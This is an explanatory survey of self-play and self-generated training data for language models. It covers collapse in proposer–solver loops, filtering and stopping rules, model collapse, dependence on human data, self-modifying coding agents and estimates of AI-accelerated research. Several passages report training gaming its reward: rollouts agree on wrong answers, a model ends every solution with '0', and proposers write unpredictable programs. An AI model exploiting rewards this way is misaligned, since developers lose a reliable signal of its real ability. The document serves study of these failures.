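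$$P = 0.5\,[P_{\max} - 0.5]_+ + 0.5\,[P_{\text{mean}} - 0.25]_+$$

The brackets turn negative values into zero. A question with a closest match of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.35 has a penalty of $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.25$.

With this method, the 4B model improved for all five iterations and reached 52.6%. The final score fell to 49.6% without the memory penalty and to 50.5% without the comparison of solution methods. At the end, GPT-4o still judged 53% of the proposer's questions to be duplicates. The questions also got harder only slowly; the untrained model solved 47.5% of a sample from the first iteration and 39.0% of one from the fifth.

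Vocabulary dropout is a simpler remedy. It blocks a random selection of tokens while the proposer writes, so the proposer can't keep reusing one successful template. This recovers variety in wording, but the proposer may write the same problem with "ducks" in place of "chickens". Another remedy, taken from evolutionary search, is to keep an archive of problems sorted by type and repeatedly prompt the proposer for the neglected types. This can recover topics that the proposer has abandoned, if someone has defined a category for them.

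These remedies all rely on what the proposer has already learned. In SPICE, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, the proposer instead receives a document from a large collection and writes a question whose answer is in it. The solver has to answer without seeing the document. New documents keep bringing in new subjects, and the label comes from the text instead of a vote. Liu and colleagues reported average gains of about nine points in mathematics and ten in general reasoning. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search environment in a similar way. Its proposer receives less reward for simple questions as the solver improves, which encourages questions that need more search steps.

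### Filtering the problems or improving the rewards

Absolute Zero uses the executor twice, to reject bad problems and to score answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated these uses to see which one keeps training stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the outputs of Python programs it had written itself, and varied three things:

- With the filter on, a program entered the training set only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, any readable proposal entered.
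- The solver's reward depended either on the truth (whether its answer matched the executor's output) or on agreement (the share of 16 rollouts that gave the same answer).
- The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate. The researchers measured success either against the executor's output or against the output that the proposer itself had claimed.

They repeated the experiment with a tiny programming language of 15 operators, in which every valid expression evaluates to a single whole number. The table shows accuracy on separate test problems. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the tiny language.

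| Filter | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | truth | truth | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | truth | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | own claim | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | truth | truth | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | own claim | truth | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | truth | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | own claim | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, the results depended almost entirely on the filter. With it, even a solver given no feedback on whether its answers were right improved from 0.14 to 0.67. The best available rewards did not prevent collapse when the filter was absent.

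Training without the filter failed in two ways. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its rollouts, they converged on the same answer whether or not it was correct. Within about 200 steps, the agreement reward was near its maximum and true accuracy was near zero. When the solver was rewarded for correct answers, the training set filled with programs whose output depended on accidents, such as the order in which Python stores a set. Reasoning can't predict such outputs, so the reward contained no useful information. In the tiny language, which can't express such programs, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy.

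Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than reward design. The evidence supports this for the rewards they tried, but their proposer reward made filtering unusually important. It was highest for problems the solver never gets right, and an easy way to create such a problem is to write a program with unpredictable output. Absolute Zero's reward for such a problem would be zero. The runs also lasted at most 700 steps, and in the self-grading experiments by He and colleagues, some majority-vote runs stayed stable for longer than that before they got worse.

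With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, training collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the executor's output than when it used the proposer's own claim. Pu and colleagues suggest that a proposer with access to the executor's output writes cleaner programs. Rollouts agree more easily on clean programs, so the solver reaches perfect agreement faster, and its reward does not depend on whether the shared answer is right. This is plausible, but both runs ended near zero, and in the tiny language the run with the better-informed proposer ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

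Pu and colleagues then took the configuration with no truth in either reward and let a fixed share of the failing programs through the filter. Test accuracy was 67.4% when none got through, 65.1% when 20% did, and 0.4% when 40% did. In the 40% case, a broader average over several kinds of task was still slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

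Self-play tolerates less error than the earlier formula for noisy verifiers suggests. A 40% leak corresponds to $J = 0.6$. A model training on a fixed set of problems should still learn at that value, though slowly. In self-play, bad problems also influence what the proposer writes next, so the errors compound.

This filter would be hard to build for problems in ordinary language, because nobody can run a word problem twice to see whether it has a definite answer. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver, but a judge that develops in the same loop may share their mistakes.

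Even with the strict filter, accuracy eventually levelled off. It rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer contributed new problems, then more slowly until step 440 as the solver practised on stored ones. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training set. Loosening the filter did not help, because the extra problems it let in were bad.

### Measuring whether a round contains anything new

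Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a way to detect when a loop has run out of new material. After each round, they train a separate small language model, Pythia-160M, on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how well it predicts the next round's text. For a text $x$, the prediction cost per token is

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{k} \log M_{t-1}(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

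where $M_{t-1}$ is the small model trained on round $t-1$. The learnable information gain of round $t$ is the difference between the average costs of the two rounds:

$$C_t = \bar\ell(\mathcal{D}_t) - \bar\ell(\mathcal{D}_{t-1})$$

If the prediction loss per token is 1.2 on the old round's text and 1.5 on the new round's, the gain is 0.3. If the loss is 1.2 on both, the gain is zero, because the new text is no harder to predict than the old.

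With a perfectly fitted small model, the gain equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. A round can therefore score zero despite containing new material, if its text has become less varied overall. Nonsense can also score highly, since it is hard to predict. The measure is better for detecting that a loop has started repeating itself than for detecting that it is learning something useful.

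Wang and colleagues stop training once $C_t$ has stayed below a tenth of its first value, $C_1$, for two rounds in a row. They tested the rule on 15-round runs of six methods, all with Qwen3-4B-Base. The table shows four of these methods, with the round in brackets.

| Method | Best accuracy | Accuracy where the rule stops | Accuracy at round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 43.0% (4) | 43.0% (4) | 28.9% |
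| Absolute Zero | 48.3% (9) | 47.2% (7) | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 48.7% (9) | 47.9% (8) | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 49.9% (8) | 48.4% (7) | 45.5% |

In the basic loop, the gain reached zero at round 3 and accuracy peaked at round 4. The paper's main text calls this run R-Zero, but the appendix describes it as a simpler loop that the researchers built and graded against true answers. The separate R-Zero run peaked at round 9. The table's absolute scores are also puzzling because they are supposedly for MATH, on which the paper elsewhere gives the untrained model 68.0%. The scores are more useful for comparing rounds than for judging how much self-play helped.

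R-Diverse declined too, so its memory bank seems to have only delayed the problem. In the basic loop, the model was losing correct solutions, as in the entropy collapse described earlier. The number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 at the peak to 1.4 at round 15, and pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%.

Across all six methods, the rule gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% at round 15. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems no longer improved gave 47.0%. The rule is therefore mainly useful to developers who have no labelled problems, since those who have some would do slightly better to use them.

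Wang and colleagues also weight training toward questions and answers to which the small model assigns low probability. The full method averaged 53.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.2% without the weighting or the stopping rule. The stopping rule alone accounted for about two-thirds of that improvement. Adding selected outside problems after the loop had stopped raised the average to 55.7%.

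They offer a theoretical reason why a closed loop runs dry. Let $X$ be the ability that the model is supposed to acquire and $P_t$ its parameters at round $t$. If neither the problem writing nor the training uses any outside signal about $X$, then

$$I(P_{t+1}; X) \le I(P_t; X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing what the model already contains cannot add information about $X$. R-Zero roughly fits this description, while Absolute Zero does not, because the executor brings in facts about what programs do. But the inequality does not rule out improvement. As the theory of sharpening showed, a model can become more accurate by making better use of information it already has.

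### Why self-play worked in board games

AlphaZero became stronger than a world-champion chess program without a memory bank, a repetition penalty or a filter for bad problems. It needed no filter because the rules of chess ensure that every position that arises in play is legal and every finished game has a definite result. Similarly, every valid expression in Pu and colleagues' tiny language has one value.

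The opponent also keeps the difficulty right. A player facing an equally strong copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, so nobody has to design a reward for moderately difficult problems. Neither side can gain by making the game ambiguous, whereas a proposer can gain by writing an ambiguous word problem. When one side finds a better move, the other has to find a reply, which leads to positions neither has seen before. When a solver gets better at the rabbit problem, that problem becomes less rewarding to propose, but the proposer can respond with bigger numbers instead of inventing a different kind of question.

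Programming is closer to chess than most language tasks are, because running a program shows what it does. Yet Absolute Zero's performance also peaked and then declined in Wang and colleagues' runs, so reliable checking is not enough to prevent this decline.

One remaining difference is that a chess program plays the same game in training and in testing, while a language model that trains on problems it invents must then solve other people's. SPIRAL trains language models by having them play games against themselves that have a winner and a loser, so the rules decide who wins and the opponent is well matched. In Li and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, SPIRAL averaged 47.0% on mathematics, up from 42.6% before this training. R-Zero, which practises on mathematics questions, reached 49.1% at its best, even though many of its questions had wrong labels.

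## How much human data does the loop still need?

Nearly every language model discussed so far was trained on an enormous amount of human writing before it began learning from its own answers. Some researchers hope that most of the training after that point can use self-generated answers.

### The case for needing less

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model. They add that imitation can't supply discoveries nobody has made yet. A model trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might reason about physics in Newtonian terms, and to get beyond them it would have to test its ideas against the world, as physicists did. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton argued in 2019 that the biggest advances come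 from machines that learn for themselves with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge.

Human judgement can also limit a model. If an expert scores a plan before anyone carries it out, the model can't learn strategies that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards based on consequences, such as a report on whether a cake was good from someone who has eaten it, rather than an expert's prediction from the recipe.

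Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system. The program still needed the human proofs to get started and the proving system to check its work. Silver and Sutton also keep a role for people, suggesting that a small amount of user feedback could steer a large amount of autonomous learning.

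Expert labels are also expensive, as Yang and colleagues point out. If an expert needed ten minutes to grade a solution, grading the 512 rollouts in each training step of R1-Zero would take 85 hours, and grading the whole run would take almost 900,000 hours.

### How much human text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would use up the stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still cites those dates.

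*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts typical training sets at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, training sets recently grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that rate, a developer who starts at 20 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in 2.7 years. The developer would reach the limit of a 100-trillion-token stock of human data in 1.6 years, and of a 1,000-trillion-token stock in 3.9 years, so a tenfold difference in the stock changes the date by little more than two years.

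Epoch AI doubts that this growth rate will hold and expects images, video and model-generated data to make up for much of the shortage. Reasoning training is the most promising case because developers can spend more computing power on rollouts while adding human data slowly. Model-written text is less promising as a replacement for human text in pretraining, and Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for a shortage. Mixing model-written and human text sometimes made training five to ten times faster, but the final models were no better than those trained on human text alone.

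### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a more serious problem, which they called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. When each new model trains on the previous model's output, rare content disappears first, and later outputs resemble the original data less and less.

A normal distribution shows how it happens. Draw $n$ samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw $n$ samples from the new one, and repeat. The expected variance after each generation is

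$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\sigma^2_{t+1}\big] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\hat\sigma^2_t$$

The variance shrinks because the fit measures spread around the samples' own average, which is always at least as close to them as the true average is. With 100 samples, the variance is expected to fall by 1% per generation, which halves it after 69 generations. With ten samples, this takes about seven. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the average variance across runs constant but doesn't prevent collapse. Sampling errors still multiply from one generation to the next, so the variance shrinks in a typical run, while a few runs in which it grows keep the average constant.

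Text can lose rare content in the same way. If 1% of a model's solutions use a certain method, a sample of 100 solutions contains none of them 37% of the time. A new model that copies the frequencies in such a sample will never use the method. Unlike entropy collapse, this loss does not require a reward.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that developers don't normally throw away their real data. They studied what happens when each generation adds synthetic data to everything collected before. For linear regression, they proved that the error keeps growing if synthetic data replace the real data, but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate.

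The same is true of the normal distribution. Suppose each generation adds $n$ new samples to the pool and the next fit uses the whole pool. The $t$-th fit then multiplies the expected variance by $1 - 1/(nt^2)$, and the product over all generations is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n t^2}\right) = \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

With $n = 100$, this is 0.984, so the expected variance never falls by more than 1.6%, even once real data make up a negligible share of the pool. But fitting only the original 100 samples would have kept 99% of the variance, so the synthetic samples made the estimate slightly worse. Stanford HAI likewise reports that keeping real data can prevent collapse, but that adding more data does not necessarily improve the model.

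In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues replied that even a small constant share of synthetic data, such as 1%, can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. A simple average shows why. Suppose we estimate the average of a quantity with a standard deviation of 1 from $N$ data points, and a share $f$ of them come from a source whose average is wrong by $b$. The expected squared error is about

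$$f^2 b^2 + \frac{1}{N}$$

With $f = 0.01$ and $b = 1$, the first term is 0.0001, and more data does not reduce it. At a million data points, the error is about 100 times what it would be with real data alone.

These results are compatible, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data keeps reducing it. The first result may reassure a developer who wants to avoid damage, but one who hopes to replace the next 100 trillion tokens of human text with generated text has more reason to worry about the second.

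### What a verifier changes

These calculations assume that nobody checks the synthetic data. A verifier reduces both the number of errors and their effect on the next model. In the last example, a check that removed nine in ten of the bad data points would cut the permanent error by a factor of about 100. The remaining errors could still matter if they were all biased in the same direction, as the experiments with systematic verifier errors showed.

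However, a verifier can't recover a method that has disappeared from the samples. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* by asking for varied solutions. They took 7,473 GSM8K problems with answers, and up to 64 problem-solving strategies inspired by George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 128 solutions for each combination of problem and strategy. An answer checker removed the wrong ones, and a reward model picked the solution that best followed the strategy. Using all 64 strategies required generating about 61 million solutions.

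The researchers trained the model on the selected solutions before applying GRPO. They also tried preparing it with one round of STaR instead. The table shows pass@64 averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Preparation | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| STaR | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| 16 strategies per problem | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| 64 strategies per problem | 48.2% | 47.6% |

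With 16 strategies, the gain was almost four points over ordinary GRPO but less than two over the untrained model. Much of the gain over GRPO came from avoiding the loss that GRPO caused on its own.

The correctness filter was essential. When the researchers selected solutions that followed the strategies but reached wrong answers, the model did worse than with GRPO alone on all six benchmarks. This is a harsher test than removing the filter, because unfiltered data would include some correct solutions.

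Variety also reduced the number of problems needed for this stage. Sixteen solutions to each of 463 problems worked about 7% better, in relative terms, than one solution to each of 7,408 problems. The model's own solutions were more varied than those of QwQ-32B, a stronger model, and led to a higher pass@64 after GRPO. But the variety depended on strategies that a human mathematician had described, along with four worked examples of each.

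### What people supply to a "label-free" system

Systems that claim to need no labels still depend on people in other ways. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, describe a system that writes its own mathematics problems and uses a majority vote as the answer. People supplied the following:

| Input | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Existing knowledge | Two models that had already learned from human text and instructions |
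| Problems | 500 examples without answers, drawn from all difficulty levels of MATH |
| Prompt | A template for writing new problems based on examples |
| Answer format | A final answer that software can extract and compare |
| Reward rule | 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise, with the shortest answer winning a tie |
| Filters | Limits on length, similarity and agreement, and a ban on words such as "graph" |
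| Domain | Mathematics, where most problems have one short answer |
| Evaluation | Six benchmarks with known answers |

The most important of SeRL's filters discards a problem if too many or too few of the model's answers agree. With this filter, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 52.6% on MATH-500. Without it, the model learned to end its solutions with "0" whatever the problem, and scored 11.6%. Removing any of the other filters lowered the score by between four and five points.

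Absolute Zero and R-Zero need even fewer example problems, but they depend on most of the other inputs. For example, people designed Absolute Zero's three types of task and wrote the software that executes its programs.

Human examples can also widen the range of problems a proposer writes. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a collection contains. Without examples, 1,000 tasks written by DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0. When the model was prompted with examples from a pool of 175, the tasks produced by the best method scored 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the pool itself. The score doesn't measure usefulness, and a set of 1,000 tasks has more room for variety than a set of 175. Still, the result suggests that a small number of well-chosen human examples can influence a much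 larger set of generated tasks.

### How few labels are enough?

Fang and colleagues compared SeRL with ordinary reinforcement learning on all 7,500 MATH training problems and their answers, and with majority voting on the same problems without the answers. The scores below are simple averages of the five mathematics benchmarks they used.

| Training | Human problems | Human answers | Rounds | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
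|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 47.3% | 69.3% |
| True answers | 7,500 | 7,500 | 1 | 53.8% | 69.6% |
| Majority vote | 7,500 | 0 | 1 | 54.6% | 70.2% |
| SeRL | 500 | 0 | 1 | 52.8% | 69.9% |
| SeRL | 500 | 0 | 3 | 54.7% | 71.0% |

The headline claim that 500 unlabelled problems can match 7,500 labelled ones rests on comparing three rounds of SeRL with one round of ordinary training. After one round each, SeRL scored a point lower on Llama. Removing the answers from all 7,500 problems didn't hurt performance, so SeRL's lower score probably came from having fewer human problems, though differences of a point could also be chance.

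The Qwen results are weak evidence of how many labels a model needs, because even 7,500 true answers raised Qwen's average score by only 0.4 points. Fang and colleagues think Qwen had already trained extensively on MATH data. If so, the 500 problems were only a small part of the relevant human data that contributed to its score.

In 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem with its answer, and its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as with about 1,200 labelled problems. A model can't learn that much mathematics from one problem, so training must mostly have brought out what it already knew, including how to present an answer. Consistent with this, a larger Qwen mathematics model had also improved greatly when trained with random rewards.

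The gains from self-training also don't continue indefinitely. Yu and colleagues trained models on labels that their method selected itself. Over three rounds, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 45.3% to 50.6% and the 1.5B version from 37.1% to 40.3%, but further rounds brought little gain or made the models worse. With SeRL, the accuracy of a majority vote among 16 answers also did not keep rising from round to round. A few labels may therefore be enough to bring a model to the limit set by majority voting, but not to raise that limit.

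### Where there is no cheap check

A literature review by Yu and colleagues found that most research on self-play concerns mathematics, programming and other areas where software can check an answer. AlphaProof could generate and check 100 million proofs because each check required only computing time. A lawyer may learn whether a contract clause works only if a dispute reaches court, years later. A company can try a strategy only once, and the result also depends on competitors and the economy. Silver and Sutton list profit, exam results and health measurements as possible rewards, but many such signals arrive too slowly and too rarely for a training run with millions of rollouts.

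For writing and general advice, developers fall back on reward models and language-model judges, often with a rubric. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Without a rubric, the judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, about as good as guessing or worse. With a rubric, it ranged from 64% to 84%. The researchers chose the examples to expose these biases, so error rates on ordinary answers should be lower. But even the best judge got 16% of the examples wrong, which leaves a policy many errors to exploit. Rubrics save labour because one set of criteria can grade many answers, but someone still has to choose the criteria.

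Fang and colleagues suggest turning other knowledge-based tasks into multiple-choice questions so that majority voting works. For instance, a legal question could offer four possible rulings. This would let a model practise choosing a ruling, but not drafting the argument for it.

Practice on mathematics may also improve reasoning elsewhere. After SeRL, Llama's score on the humanities questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 26.7% to 28.1%, mainly because of law questions that involve logical reasoning. Qwen's overall score on the test barely changed. RRV and colleagues found larger gains on reasoning about stories. On murder mysteries, the untrained model scored 50.5%, the model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 53.2%, and the model trained on 64 strategies before GRPO scored 57.4%. These tests all have known answers, so they don't measure whether the models would write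 better legal arguments or mysteries.

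## Can a system improve the way it improves?

In the loops described so far, training changes a model's weights, while people write the code that runs the loop. Some newer systems can rewrite parts of the loop itself, such as the code around the model or the procedure for making its training data.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". Jürgen Schmidhuber later described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for complex software. Practical systems rely on tests instead, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026).

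### Searching with an archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this approach to coding agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor, in a loop. Researchers call the code around the model, including its instructions and tools, a harness. Each agent edits its own harness, while the model's weights stay fixed.

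The search begins with an archive that contains one simple agent. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads records of the parent's attempts at tasks and suggests a change. The parent then makes this change to a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

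The chance of picking agent $i$ as a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks the agent solved and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has nine children, while agent B solves 30% and has none. A's weight is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and B's is 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so in an archive of these two the program would pick B about 70% of the time. Once B has two children, its weight falls to 0.04, and A is again the more likely choice.

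This is the gambler's problem with agents in place of slot machines. The first factor favours agents that have done well, and the second favours those the program has tried least, much like the bonus in UCB. A policy can lose a solution it rarely produces, but an agent in the archive stays unchanged and can become a parent fifty rounds later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. A separate search on Polyglot, a coding benchmark that covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench figure may be slightly inflated because the search selected agents by their scores on the same benchmark.

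The researchers also ran the search without the archive, so that every round built on the latest agent. This version improved far less. A bad edit could weaken the agent that had to make the next one, and the search had no earlier agent to return to. With the archive, the best agent's ancestors included some that had scored below their parents, which a search that kept only improvements would have discarded.

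Another comparison tests more directly whether the system got better at improving itself. The researchers made the original agent do all the editing, so later agents could not use their better coding skills to modify themselves. Progress slowed sooner and final performance was lower, which suggests that the better agents were also better at modifying agents. However, the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parent agents never changed.

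Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak and strong recursive self-improvement. In the weak kind, a system optimises its performance within a fixed method and eventually reaches diminishing returns, while in the strong kind it also improves its ability to improve. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine seems to have done so to a limited extent, since its editors got better, but they worked within a search that people had designed and that could not itself improve.

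A high score also doesn't guarantee good descendants. Suppose one agent solves 45% of its tasks but its best child solves 44%, while another agent solves 40% and has a child that solves 50%. The second agent is the more useful parent. A later system, the Huxley Gödel Machine, therefore estimates the long-term promise of all of an agent's descendants instead of using the agent's own score. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also changes the evaluators along with the agents, in limited stages intended to keep the scores stable.

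### Revising programs and training data

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs other than its own harness. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. Gemini language models then generate edits, and an archive keeps a varied set of good programs to build on. The models' weights and the scoring function stay fixed during the search.

Some of the programs were part of Google's own AI infrastructure, and Google DeepMind reported that one of them cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini models had therefore helped speed up the training of Gemini models. This is a feedback loop, but a weak one. If ten generations in a row each cut training time by 1%, the last would still take about 90% of the original time to train.

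In SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues in 2025, a model writes its own training data. It reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of its implications. A copy of the model trains on these notes and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that led to the best answers, so the model learns to write notes that it can learn from.

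After training on the passages alone, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. When it also trained on notes from the SEAL-trained model, it answered 47.0% correctly, slightly more than the 46.3% it reached with notes by GPT-4.1, a far more capable model. People still chose the passages, the questions and the reinforcement learning method. The model also tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones. Scoring one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds because it required training a copy of the model.

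### When improvement feeds on itself

Whether progress speeds up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. In a simple model from the economics of research, each doubling of research input yields $r$ doublings of research capability. If AI systems do all the research, any gain in capability becomes an equal gain in the next round's research input. The table shows the effects of one initial doubling of input in this case.

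| Round | Gain if r = 1.5 | Gain if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 doublings (×2.8) | 0.5 doublings (×1.41) |
| 2 | 2.25 doublings (×4.8) | 0.25 doublings (×1.19) |
| 3 | 3.375 doublings (×10.4) | 0.125 doublings (×1.09) |
| All three | 7.125 doublings (×140) | 0.875 doublings (×1.83) |

When $r$ is 1.5, each round brings a larger gain than the one before. When $r$ is 1, each round brings one doubling. When $r$ is 0.5, the gains shrink so fast that they never add up to more than one doubling. Progress can still continue with $r$ below 1 if people keep adding chips and researchers, but it won't sustain itself.

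Nobody knows what $r$ is for AI research. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it for several kinds of software, and some of their estimates were above 1 and others below. The value of $r$ may also fall over time as researchers use up the easier ideas.

The calculation leaves out computing power, which AI researchers need for their experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites a rough formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is

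$$S = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is the speed-up in researchers' labour and $C$ is the growth in computing power. If $C$ stays the same, doubling the labour gives only 0.55 doublings of research input. With $r = 1.5$, the gains shrink over three rounds from 0.83 to 0.68 to 0.56 doublings. Progress would accelerate on a fixed supply of chips only if $r$ exceeded 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The exponents are little more than informed guesses, but they show how two people could agree about $r$ and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

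### What could hold research back

The supply of chips is currently growing. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula would multiply research input by about 1.6 a year without help from AI. A shortage of chips or electricity would slow this source of progress and weaken any feedback from AI labour.

Experiments also take time to run. If an experiment takes two days to set up and five to run, cutting the set-up to an hour shortens the total from seven days to about five, which is only 1.4 times faster. Researchers can run several experiments at once, but that takes more chips, and it doesn't help if each experiment depends on the result of the last.

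Faster set-up can still increase exploration. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). People will have skipped some of these ideas for good reason, so the number of experiments probably grows faster than the number of useful results.

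Smaller improvements take more tasks to detect. Suppose two agents are tested on separate random sets of tasks, and each solves about half. Distinguishing a difference of five percentage points from chance takes about 800 tasks per agent, and distinguishing a difference of one point takes about 20,000. A search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's may therefore use more and more of its budget on testing. The problem is worse for a new training method, because a single test can require training a whole model.

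Someone also has to choose what to try. Chen and colleagues distinguish between checking whether an idea worked and deciding which ideas deserve a test. Better verifiers would make the checking easier, but not the deciding. They also mention "scientific amnesia", in which a system's results improve from one research campaign to the next but it accumulates no knowledge of method. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided most of the problem of choosing what to try because its designers had already defined a better agent as one that solves more programming tasks.

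The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. But AI systems do a growing share of the work between those two steps.

### What Anthropic's code output implies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. In June 2026, the company reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May, and that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In September, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings by its own models. None of these self-reported figures measures how fast the models are improving.

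Kwa estimated how much more productive researchers become when they produce eight times as much code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has sped up nothing else. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output is then the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work, so eight times the code makes a researcher $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times as productive. If AI helps less with important code than with routine code, this factor falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. By Greenblatt's formula, this would make research as a whole about 1.7 times as fast.

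However, AI-written code may be longer for the same function. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this lowers researcher productivity to about 2 and the overall speed-up to about 1.5. Researchers may also produce code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as code for a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions and the conclusion.

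Direct estimates from staff seem less reliable than this calculation. In the same 2025 experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools were older and the users less experienced, but the result shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed. When Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring of 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took the claim to mean that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, and considered that very unlikely.

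### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had also doubted this kind of evidence. In a May 2026 review, it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, and that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026).

Anthropic later invited METR to examine its internal data, which METR did from 12 August to 29 October. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models.

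In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

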